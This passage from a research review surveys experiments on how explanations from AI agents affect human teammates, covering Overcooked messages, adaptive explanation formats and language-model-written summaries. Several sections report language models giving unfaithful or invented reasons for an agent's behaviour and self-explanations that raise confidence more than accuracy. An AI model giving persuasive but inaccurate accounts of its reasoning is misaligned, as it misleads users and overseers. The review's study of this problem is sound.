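| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average team score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Average improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Working-alliance bond (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Teams with explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for teams without them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Based on the reported test, the data are consistent with explanations causing anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of 3 or 4.

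Teams with explanations may have improved faster, by 9.3 points per session instead of 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Part of the reason may be that they started further behind. If scores rose in a straight line, these averages imply that teams with explanations went from about 100 points in the first session to 128 in the last, and teams without them from about 118 to 132. That pattern would suggest that the messages distracted people at first and that people then got used to them. Fernandes and Sardinha propose, more optimistically, that explanations help people adapt to the agent. Four short sessions are not enough to tell which account is right, but a longer study could help, because teams with explanations should eventually overtake the others only if the explanations help people adapt.

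The clearest result was in ratings of the working-alliance bond, a questionnaire score for how close and mutually supportive people feel the partnership to be. The bond was much lower with speech than with text or no messages, and the latter two did not differ significantly. Its p-value was 0.003, below the threshold of 0.0038 that the researchers set to account for comparing 13 ratings.

Their explanation is that the spoken messages sounded like promises that the agent couldn't keep. The manager chose a subtask again at every step of the game, using only the current situation, with no plan and no record of what it had announced. The agent could therefore announce that it would fetch an onion and switch to fetching a dish at the next step. The game ran at ten frames a second, so if each frame was one step, the manager made about 40 choices while one text message was on the screen. The six-second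 gap between messages probably made the problem worse, since the agent could abandon an announced subtask without being able to say so.

One participant in the text group told Fernandes and Sardinha that the agent repeatedly announced one action and then carried out a different one. This participant then began watching the agent's movements instead of trusting the messages. Others in the text group hardly noticed the messages, and one discovered them only in the last session. Participants who heard the messages spoken aloud could not overlook them in this way.

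The messages faithfully reported the subtask the manager had selected at that moment, but they were unreliable as forecasts. The invented car from earlier has the same problem, even though its policy is a fixed tree. "I'm moving right" is true when the car selects that action, but if a lorry fills the gap a moment later, the car will brake. Someone who heard only that sentence may feel misled by the braking, which they would have expected if they knew the whole tree. Plans written by language-model agents raise a similar problem if the agent isn't required to follow them.

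It is plausible that people felt a weaker bond because the agent announced subtasks and then dropped them, but the experiment didn't test this directly. The researchers don't report how often this happened, or whether people who experienced it more often felt a weaker bond. The voice came from each participant's own browser, so its quality varied, and an unpleasant voice could also have lowered the ratings. A better test would compare two agents with the same voice, one that can switch subtasks at any step and one that normally finishes the subtask it announces.

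Fernandes and Sardinha recommend building agents of the second kind, which commit to a plan for longer than one step. They also want the agent to have a model of its human partner, because participants asked for more than a running commentary. One participant wanted the agent to notice people's mistakes and suggest corrections. If the human picks up the onion first, however, an agent that still goes to fetch one is reliable but useless. Announcing a change of plan might be enough in such cases and would require less retraining.

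The study had too few people to settle most of these questions. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between explanations and no explanations only if that difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations. The observed difference in scores was about 0.5 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of that size with the same reliability would take roughly 60 people per group. The bond result was statistically significant, but it depends on ten people in the speech group, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. Most participants were also keen gamers, with an average self-rated familiarity of 8.1 out of 10, so the results may not apply to beginners.

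### When the agent displays its guess about the human

A much larger experiment also found no gain from sharing information during play. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) reports results from 279 people who each controlled a worker walking to one of several numbered stations. An agent had to work out which station the worker was heading for and bring the right tool. Some participants could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and some could not see it at all.

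The three groups hardly differed in the number of steps they took (p = 0.965) or the time they needed (p = 0.928), and their ratings of satisfaction and workload did not differ significantly either. This was despite a display that should be easy to use. If it still includes two stations, the person can choose a step towards one and away from the other, which lets the agent determine where to go.

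Despite this, the paper's title states that sharing the agent's beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception". The evidence comes from written comments, which the researchers sorted into themes with ChatGPT and then checked. About half of the people with the permanent display described deliberately trying to influence the agent, while over a third of those without it described being confused by the agent's behaviour. These comments suggest that the display changed how people thought about the task. They are weak evidence that people liked the collaboration more, since the satisfaction ratings were not clearly higher.

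Amitai and colleagues suspect that interpreting the display caused brief moments of overload that a questionnaire at the end couldn't detect. People also may not have needed the display. The agent ruled out stations when the worker moved away from them, and about 65% of participants in every group remarked that the agent followed the worker's direction. Someone who has worked out that rule can guess what the display will show. The researchers cite two studies from 2023 in which agents or robots shared their intentions and people trusted them more, again without significantly better performance.

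### Deciding whether to accept an updated agent

People may also have to decide whether to rely on an agent at all. This decision is especially hard after retraining, because the new policy may be better in some situations and worse in others. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a small board while avoiding lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each move.

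In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then looked through a set of ready-made policies and proposed the one that agreed best with all their corrections so far. This imitates retraining without the wait. Three of the four groups watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep:

- One group saw both policies on the board where they had just given their corrections.
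- Another saw them on a randomly chosen board.
- A third saw them on the board where their scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient contrast.

The fourth group learned only that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically. After the five rounds, everyone chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score.

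The researchers counted an update as an improvement if the new policy had a higher average score across 18 boards. People who saw the salient contrast were best at judging whether an update was an improvement. The difference was largest for updates that made the agent worse, of which they rejected 72.7%, while people who saw the original board rejected 42.0%.

Participants had been watching the agent on the board where they had corrected it, which was where a bad update was most likely to look good. The system had picked each new policy because it agreed with the participant's corrections, many of them made on that board. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on that board, but only 65% improved its average across all the boards. Seeing the original board did help people judge whether the agent had improved there.

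Despite this difference, satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 4.98 for the original board, 4.90 for the salient contrast and 4.61 for the random board. People who saw the original board agreed most strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent's behaviour. They averaged 5.06, compared with 4.55 for the salient contrast and 4.47 for the random board, and both differences were significant (p = 0.042).

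That rating is reasonable, because everything else stays the same on the original board, which makes the effect of the feedback easiest to see there. But the rating is not evidence that people can tell whether the agent is better overall. A developer could show both boards, as Solomon and colleagues suggest, so that people see what their corrections did and where the new policy goes wrong.

The results for delegation are weaker. People who saw the salient contrast were the most willing to let the agent play, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02). The comparisons with the original board and with no demonstration had p-values of 0.068 and 0.078. All three tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would give p-values about twice as large.

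More delegation is not always better, so it is more encouraging that people in the salient-contrast group who delegated had better agents than those who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006). The researchers found no such difference in the other groups. The salient-contrast group also ended up with better agents on average (9.77 points) than the random-board group (9.02) and the group with no choice (8.11). The researchers report no significant advantage in final scores over the group that saw the original board.

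A practical obstacle to this method is that finding the board where the scores differ most requires knowing how the participant values each outcome. In the experiment, everyone used the same points. But a system with this information could calculate which policy scores better across all the boards and reject harmful updates without asking anyone. People's input is most needed when nobody has written down their preferences. The system could then look for situations in which the two policies behave most differently, but the experiment didn't test whether this works as well.

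A single striking example can also mislead people. For example, a new policy might gain one point on each of 17 boards and lose five on the last. It is better on average, but the board with the largest difference makes it look worse. This didn't seem to cause much trouble in the experiment, since people who saw the salient contrast were also slightly better at judging helpful updates across the boards than people who saw the original board. The problem could matter more where failures are rare but dramatic.

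### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Inappropriate compliance means accepting an agent's advice when it is wrong. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) offers a simple way to reduce it, and later studies of city navigation also measure it. In the 2022 experiment, 105 people ran a restaurant kitchen in a game, most of them with advice from a planning program called Manager Molly. They had to prepare several meals by set times, so it mattered which job they did first.

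The researchers deliberately made about 15% of the recommendations bad in three of the seven groups. These recommendations were for an action that belonged to a later meal. The mistake was not obvious because the action would be useful eventually, even though it wasted time at the time it was recommended.

One group received only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato". Another received a causal-link explanation, which listed every meal the action could contribute to: the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger. The third received a subgoal explanation, which named the one meal the program was working on, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal". If the pasta is due first, only the subgoal explanation makes it clear that the program is working on the wrong meal. The causal-link explanation is longer and also true, but it doesn't show which meal the program is working on.

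All three groups followed good advice about equally often. The group with subgoal explanations avoided more of the bad advice in both games played with the adviser, although the difference was significant in only one. This suggests that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, instead of just making them more suspicious.

Participants then played a final game without the adviser. Those who had received subgoal explanations, whether from a reliable or an unreliable adviser, delivered meals with significantly less delay than those who had received unreliable advice with no explanation. They had apparently learned something about how to organise the work. However, the researchers don't report a significant advantage over people who had never had an adviser, so part of the difference could be harm from the bad advice.

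Another 20 people watched short clips from the game and chose which kind of message they preferred for understanding the chef's next action. They chose subgoal explanations, which had also helped other participants most, significantly more often than either alternative. The clips showed only good actions, so these people were not judging how well an explanation would expose a mistake.

A subgoal explanation probably works here because it adds only a few words to the advice, and the player can check them against the list of delivery times on the screen. The Overcooked agent's messages also named subtasks, but they described what the agent was about to do, and its next choice could contradict them. Molly's advice was about the player's next action, so it did not commit the program to doing anything.

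### Directions that people rated well and used well

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), a study of directions through a maze-like map, also found that judgements of the explanations matched how much the explanations helped. The explanations were route descriptions written by people, not accounts of an agent's policy. The study is still relevant because the reader has to turn an explanation into a series of actions while seeing only part of the surroundings.

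Fifty people looked at complete maps and wrote messages to help a partner find a hidden treasure. They produced 1,200 descriptions of 24 maps, averaging 21 words. The researchers then used a language model to translate each description into guidance for a simulated walker, which tried to follow it. They scored each description with this formula:

U = −αR − βL + γS

R is the average number of times the walker had to reinterpret the description, L is the length of the walker's shortest successful path, and S is the share of attempts in which it reached the treasure. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. With invented weights of 2, 1 and 50, a description with one reinterpretation, a 22-step path and a 90% success rate gets −2 − 22 + 45 = 21. A vaguer description with five reinterpretations, a 30-step path and a 40% success rate gets −10 − 30 + 20 = −20.

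For each map, the researchers picked three descriptions, one each with a good, medium and bad score. Fifty new people rated how helpful these were, 50 others searched for the treasure with no description, and another 150 searched with one. Any description shortened the path by about 7.7 steps on average. Each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened it by about another 3.7 steps and raised the helpfulness rating by about 18 points.

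The raters and the walkers were different people, so the study doesn't establish that individuals know which directions will help them. The raters also saw the whole map and could trace the route to the treasure, whereas someone rating an explanation of an agent usually has no correct answer to check it against. The three descriptions for each map were designed to differ a lot in quality, so ratings might be a worse guide to two descriptions that are both fairly good.

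Better descriptions consistently raised people's ratings, but how much they shortened the path varied from map to map. The ratings also sometimes disagreed with the simulated walker's success. Zhou and colleagues found 15 descriptions that people rated highly but the walker often failed to follow, and 19 that people rated low but the walker often followed. The first group averaged 35 words, compared with 17 for the second, and more often gave exact numbers of steps. A walker that miscounts once may carry out every later instruction in the wrong place, even if the detail seems helpful. The researchers didn't test whether these descriptions also misled human walkers.

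## Choosing explanations to suit the person and the moment

In the driving experiment, people with computer science experience gained more from the tree, and in Minecraft, explanations helped some novices but slowed experts down. If no format suits everyone, a system could choose one for each person. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tried this in two studies, reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*.

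### A city with an unreliable adviser

Both studies used a simulated self-driving car in a small city. The car stopped at every intersection for the participant to choose a direction. Participants had a map that showed their position and goal but not the roadblocks. An adviser with information about the roadblocks suggested a direction and explained why. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction.

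The explanation was a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted, or a feature map, which is a saliency map of the road. In the first study, 30 people made two practice trips and then nine more, three with each format.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | Sentences first, maps second, trees last |
| Inappropriate compliance | Lower with sentences than with maps |
| Time spent considering the advice | Longer with trees than with sentences or maps |
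| Consecutive mistakes, as a share of all mistakes | Lower with trees than with sentences or maps |

All of these differences had p-values of 0.002 or less. Silva and colleagues call language the "gold standard" for this task, which seems a little strong, because they report no significant difference in compliance between sentences and trees.

They suggest that trees reduced consecutive mistakes by making it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. But people took longer over the trees, and the extra time may have helped by itself. A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because someone with 4 consecutive mistakes out of 10 scores better on this measure than someone with 2 out of 4.

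People's preferences did not predict which format they used best. Participants who favoured different formats did not differ significantly in performance.

### Spotting a planted reason

Silva and colleagues write that their results resemble those of the driving experiment, in which people predicted the car's behaviour better with a tree but found the simplified text more useful. The match is only partial, because sentences did well on a behavioural test in their study. One reason they did well is that each explained a single suggestion, so participants didn't have to search a description of the whole policy.

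Participants also had a different task, which was to judge whether the adviser's reason was a good one. The researchers made this easier by planting irrelevant reasons in the bad advice. They told participants beforehand that if an explanation mentioned something like the weather, the radio or rush hour, the adviser was malfunctioning and they should do the opposite. When the explanation was a sentence, a single word revealed the bad advice. With a feature map, people had to notice that the sky was highlighted, and with a tree, they had to check each test along the path. The differences between formats may therefore partly reflect how easy the clue was to spot.

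The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand so that flaws in existing explanation methods wouldn't affect the comparison. Real faults are rarely so easy to recognise. A real adviser might recommend turning left on the mistaken basis that construction blocks the road to the right. A participant following the rule would accept this reason because it is relevant, even though it is false. The study is good evidence about which format makes an irrelevant reason easiest to notice, but not about which best exposes a faulty agent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

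Two details further complicate the compliance results. The first study had only six possible sentences, and a few participants found it easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule, particularly when the explanations were sentences. The second study used 47 sentences and made the other formats more complicated too. A pilot with 12 people showed no significantly different trends. Some participants also recognised bad advice but followed it because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time, which no explanation format is likely to prevent.

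### Do individuals really need different formats?

The argument for personalization depends on people who differ from the majority. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability Preferences* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) reports early results from 17 people. Over a quarter of them performed best with a format other than language. About a fifth preferred trees to maps, the reverse of the overall ranking. The researchers conclude that giving everyone the most popular format would leave a sizable minority worse off.

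Maps may suit some people better and sentences others, but chance can produce the same pattern of performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone accepts 20% of bad suggestions when they are explained in sentences and 30% when they are explained with maps, and sees ten bad suggestions in each format. Sentences are better for everyone, but about 22% of people would by chance accept fewer bad suggestions with maps, and another 18% would accept the same number with both. A system that then gave maps to the 22% would make them worse off. To show that people really differ, researchers could check whether the format that worked best for a person on the first few trips also worked best on later ones.

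### How the adaptive method chooses

The method of Silva and colleagues keeps two records for each person. One counts right and wrong turns with each format. The other counts answers to a yes/no question, asked after every intersection, about whether the person would like to see more explanations in that format. From each record, the method gives every format a score:

v = −(n₋ × n / n₊) / k

Here n is the number of times the person has seen the format, n₋ is the number of bad outcomes (wrong turns or "no" answers), n₊ is the number of good outcomes, and k is the number of formats with at least one bad outcome. A softmax function then turns the three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three results.

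Suppose someone has seen each format ten times and taken one wrong turn with language, four with maps and two with trees. The scores are −0.37, −2.22 and −0.83, which give probabilities of 0.56 for language, 0.09 for maps and 0.35 for trees.

As an odd side effect, the formula penalizes a format more heavily the more it is used, because the part in brackets equals n multiplied by the odds of a bad outcome. If someone has seen 20 sentences and 10 trees and made mistakes at the same rate with both, sentences get twice the penalty. This keeps the method trying other formats, but it also penalizes a format that is working well.

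The record of turns produces a performance distribution, d_T, and the record of answers produces a preference distribution, d_P. The method mixes them:

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

The weight λ depends on whether the person seems likely to choose correctly without help. A neural network predicts the person's next turn from the car's position and heading, the goal and the nearest roadblock. It stores numbers about each person and each trip, and adjusts them as the person makes choices. If the most likely turn is correct, λ is the probability the network gives that turn, and if it is wrong, λ is 1 minus that probability. For example, if the network gives a left turn a probability of 0.8, λ is 0.8 when left is correct and 0.2 when it is wrong.

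The table shows an invented person who likes language but makes the fewest mistakes with trees:

| | Language | Map | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, d_P | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Performance, d_T | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mixture when λ = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Mixture when λ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

For example, the probability of a language explanation at λ = 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The method mostly shows the format the person likes when they will probably choose correctly, but is more likely to show the tree when it predicts a mistake. Because it picks the format at random using these probabilities, this person still has a 30% chance of getting a sentence when a mistake is predicted.

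The rule for λ works less well when the network is unsure. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 40% to a wrong left turn, 35% to the correct right turn and 25% to going straight. Then λ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the method leans towards preference even though a mistake is more likely than not. Setting λ to the probability of the correct turn, 0.35 here, would avoid the problem.

### Balanced selection against the alternatives

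In the second study, each of 60 people used the balanced method and one of four alternatives: choosing a format at random, choosing only by preference (d_P), choosing only by performance (d_T), or always using language. Each person made a training trip, two trips that let the system learn about them, and then three trips with each of their two methods.

| Alternative | People | Inappropriate compliance | Steps beyond the shortest route | Yes/no answers during trips | Fit with preferences, judged afterwards |
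|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | Balanced better (p = 0.03) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Balanced better (p = 0.04) |
| Preference only | 12 | Balanced better (p = 0.02) | Balanced better (p = 0.04) | Preference only better (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = 0.96) |
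| Language only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The comparison with preference-only selection is probably the most useful. When the system gave people the formats they asked for, they accepted more bad advice and took longer routes. This is a problem for methods that personalize only by preference. *PREF-XAI* (2026) has people rank a few explanations and uses the ranking to predict which others they would like, though it studies ordinary machine-learning models rather than sequential agents. It recovers people's preferences accurately, but a system could do that perfectly and still choose explanations that don't help.

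People did not like balanced selection significantly more than performance-only selection, even though the reason for including d_P is to please them. The study therefore doesn't show that preferences need to be considered when choosing explanations.

Balanced selection also didn't differ significantly from using language every time. Silva and colleagues infer that it won't do worse than the best single format in a new setting, and that it would save designers the work of finding that format. Twelve people are too few to establish that it won't do worse. The saving in work is doubtful because the network that predicts people's turns was trained partly on the first study's data, so a new setting would probably need a similar study.

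The positive results are also tentative. The researchers compared each pair of methods on five measures, including reading time, which makes 20 tests. Five of the tests were significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the effects are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The researchers estimate that they would have needed more than 240 participants to test everything properly.

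### Ratings during the task and afterwards

People gave more "yes" answers during the trips with preference-only selection than with balanced selection, which is unsurprising because preference-only selection uses those answers to choose the formats. When people described after the trips how well each method had suited their preferences, balanced selection seemed to do better, though not significantly.

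Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that people cared more about reaching the goal than about getting the explanations they had asked for. The results for the performance-only method support this view. It ignored people's answers, yet people later judged that it had suited their preferences about as well as the balanced method.

Also, the yes/no question was about a format, while the later question was about the whole system, so people could answer them differently without changing their minds. For example, a passenger may like every explanation and still resent arriving late. It may be wiser for a system that learns from ratings to ask for them at the end of a trip, but one rating per trip gives it much less to learn from and doesn't show which explanation helped.

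### What the method needs to know

The most serious practical obstacle is that the method requires knowing the correct turn, both to count people's mistakes and to set λ. In the experiment, a route planner supplied the correct turn, and the researchers deliberately made the adviser contradict it. A real system with that information could simply give better advice.

Silva and colleagues suggest that the correct directions could come from another source, such as satellite navigation. A system could also learn about mistakes afterwards, for instance when the car meets a roadblock and has to turn round. Learning afterwards would be enough to update d_T, but λ has to be set before the person chooses. The system would therefore need at least a rough warning that its advice might be wrong, and showing people that warning might do more good than changing the format.

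The method also needs time to learn about each user. Participants answered a question at every intersection and made two trips before personalization began, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just rented a car. The formula gives old mistakes as much weight as recent ones, so someone who struggled with trees in the first week and then learned to read them would see too few trees for a long time.

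Changing formats may also cause mistakes. The researchers in the first study kept one format for each trip partly to avoid this, whereas the balanced method can switch at any intersection. The balanced method also ignores reading time. Participants in the second study knew that the clock stopped while they decided, so taking longer to read a tree did not delay them, though it might on a real road.

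Finally, people may not want a system to keep records about them. Schrum and Gombolay (2023) proposed an experiment on what personal information people would share with a robot that adapts to them. The city method needs only turns and yes/no answers, but a log of where someone drives and how often they go wrong is still sensitive.

### Adapting the content

A system can also adapt what an explanation is about. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing each explanation based on a measured model of the user's understanding. Participants learned to predict the outputs of a neural network that distinguished between two similar Japanese characters. "Sequential" refers to the series of explanations, since the network made only single decisions.

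In each of five rounds, people saw an explanation, rated their satisfaction with it and predicted the network's answers for 12 images. The images covered correct and incorrect answers for both characters. The next explanation dealt with whichever of these four categories the person had predicted worst. One version of the method also used whichever type of explanation the person had rated higher, saliency maps or typical examples.

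That version chooses the format from people's ratings and the content from their mistakes, so it can give them the information they lack in a format they like. This wouldn't help people who like a format they can't use. Average prediction scores were consistently higher than with randomly chosen explanations, except when the method used only saliency maps. But results varied widely between people, and Yeung and colleagues say only that their approach may help. Their rule also plans only one explanation ahead, although the framework would allow planning a whole series.

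*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adapts demonstrations of a sequential agent to the learner. Suppose the agent loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each move. If it makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud, a viewer can infer that the mud penalty is at least 2 points. If it later crosses mud instead of making a detour of four extra moves, the penalty is at most 4. The teaching program keeps many estimates of the learner's beliefs and updates them after each demonstration and test answer. If a learner wrongly predicts the longer detour, they probably think the mud penalty is higher than it is, and the program can choose a demonstration to correct this.

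Lee and colleagues analysed results from three groups of 68 people. The first saw a fixed series of demonstrations, the second also took tests with feedback, and the third got all of this plus extra demonstrations and tests aimed at their mistakes. Everyone then predicted the agent's route in new situations. The researchers measured regret, the reward the agent would lose by following the person's route instead of the best one. Average regret was 0.42 in the first group and 43% lower, at 0.24, in the third (p = 0.027), but people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly. In the harder of two games, the second group found the teaching less usable than the first group did. The researchers suspect that people were frustrated to discover gaps in their knowledge without getting more help.

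Extra tests and corrections can help people learn even when everyone gets the same ones, so the gain might not come from personalization. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes using this kind of learner model to design a single course for all participants instead of personalizing it, partly to keep the results comparable with earlier work.

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, ran a better test of personalization itself. Thirty students learned how a robot behaved and then had to work out its new behaviour after a supposed software update. Everyone took quizzes, but only half received examples chosen using their answers. On questions about the robot's goals and priorities, this half averaged 86% against the others' 71% in a navigation task, and 88% against 77% in a rescue task. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

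Working out what someone believes was harder. In a preliminary study, 33 people read a description of the robot's goals, and the program tried to identify the policy they had in mind from 12 quiz answers. It succeeded for 12 people in the rescue task, which had 24 candidate policies, and for only 2 in the navigation task, which had 32. Some of the misses probably occurred because people had misunderstood the description. For another 7 people in the rescue task and 12 in the navigation task, the program chose a policy that matched the right one in about 96% of situations. That may be close enough for choosing helpful examples, unless the robot does something dangerous in the other 4%.

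## Explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations described so far took some preparation, such as fitting a tree, drawing a causal graph or writing sentence templates. A language model can turn a log of an agent's actions into readable paragraphs with much less work, and if the language model is itself the agent, it can also explain its own actions. But an explanation that reads well can misrepresent how the agent chooses its actions.

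The invented car prefers to pass on the left because its tree tests the left lane first. A language model that is given a log of the car's driving and asked to explain this preference might answer that the left lane is for faster traffic. Many human drivers would give that reason, and it is consistent with the log. The reader can't tell from the wording that the reason came from general knowledge about driving.

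*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind in a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before helping anyone. The study used 20 moments when an exploring agent's move would also have made sense for an agent that rescues people straight away. Given only samples of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in none of the 20 cases, because it interpreted the moves as rescuing. Given the relevant path through a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour, it identified the strategy in 18. The tree is a surrogate, so it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, but it helped GPT-4 avoid the most obvious interpretation.

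### Summaries of an agent's policy

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to write global explanations of agents that moved around small grid worlds, for example to find a key and unlock a door. A program translated 50 runs of each agent into sentences about what the agent saw and did, which GPT-4 Turbo then summarised.

The researchers first checked the accuracy of the text. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, with partial matches counting as half. By the same scoring, the experts agreed with 82% of the points in the language model's summaries. The researchers conclude that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) were minimal. That seems generous, since the language model's summaries fell almost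 a fifth short of full agreement, though a true statement about something that didn't happen in the video could also have lowered the score.

In a separate study, 192 people compared a text summary of an agent with a video summary made by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out important moments. They rated the text higher on every question, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent. Each person then received either text or video summaries of three agents and, for each summary, had to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than random guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent, though the text group was significantly more confident in its answers for one agent (p = 0.0008).

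The matching task was also fairly easy. One agent headed efficiently for the key and the door, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random. A reader could tell the agents apart and still have little idea which way any of them would turn next.

Readers' comments suggest why they liked the text. One was pleased that it explained why the agent took odd turns. Another believed it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as a rule for mazes of always turning right. But the agent had learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, so no such code existed. The language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were inferences. People watching a video also have to infer the agent's reasons, but they know they are guessing.

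Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations on 29 university students. The students predicted the rescue agent's next action without an explanation and then with one. In other questions, they chose the more helpful of two explanations. The table compares three alternatives with the text that GPT-4-style models wrote from the tree path.

| Alternative to the tree-based text | Which led to better predictions | Which people preferred |
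|---|---|---|
| Text a language model wrote from samples of behaviour | Tree-based text | No significant difference |
| The tree path itself, put into words by a template | Tree-based text | Tree-based text |
| Text by a human expert | No significant difference | Expert's text |

The tree-based text also led to better predictions than no explanation. But students' preferences matched their prediction results in only one of the three comparisons. In interviews, some students admitted that the text based on samples of behaviour didn't match the agent's strategy, yet they liked it at least as much because it could have described another agent. When students were asked to mark false or illogical statements, their marks had no significant relation to the actual hallucinations, so asking readers to watch for mistakes is a weak safeguard.

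Few studies have tested on people the policy explanations that language models write. These two studies had 221 participants in total, and both used simple grid worlds and language models that are now old.

### Explanations of a model's own answers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) cite evidence that a language model's explanation can be unfaithful even when it explains the model's own answer rather than another agent's behavior. They therefore tested whether such self-explanations are useful anyway.

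In one study, participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. The follow-up is called a counterfactual question because it changes something in the original. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Having participants predict the answer to the follow-up avoids a problem with many prediction tests, in which the explanation gives away the answer being predicted.

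The researchers created some follow-ups by making specific kinds of edits and had language models write the rest. The 28 participants were volunteers, and most used language models often.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
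| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Each of the seven question types had 100 answers per phase, so the gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test for it, and a change this small could easily be due to chance. They write in their abstract that explanations consistently improved accuracy for humans, but accuracy did not improve on two of the question types. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, because the explanations appeared in the second phase.

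Random guessing would get half of these questions right, so people did worse than chance when the follow-up reversed an assumption. The explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align" and had no idea what GPT-4 would say when the conditions changed. Explanations could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but it didn't.

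The task was question answering, and one answer did not affect the next question, so the study applies to sequential agents only by analogy. The models are also old, and newer ones may give better explanations, or only more persuasive ones. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, although Hong and Roth did not test for that illusion.

### Plans that people can check

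Agents built on language models often write a plan before they act. The plan is a kind of advance explanation, and a person who reads it might catch a mistake before it does harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that carried out everyday tasks in a simulation.

The researchers divided people into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone did the same six tasks and said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers had chosen three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones. These are the results for the 63 people who could change nothing:

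| Task | Plan quality (1–5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible, with clear numbered steps that covered most of what the task required.

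In the currency task, the plan was plausible but wrong. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction when it followed the plan as written. A tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step. The task still succeeded only 10% and 13% of the time in the two groups with editing.

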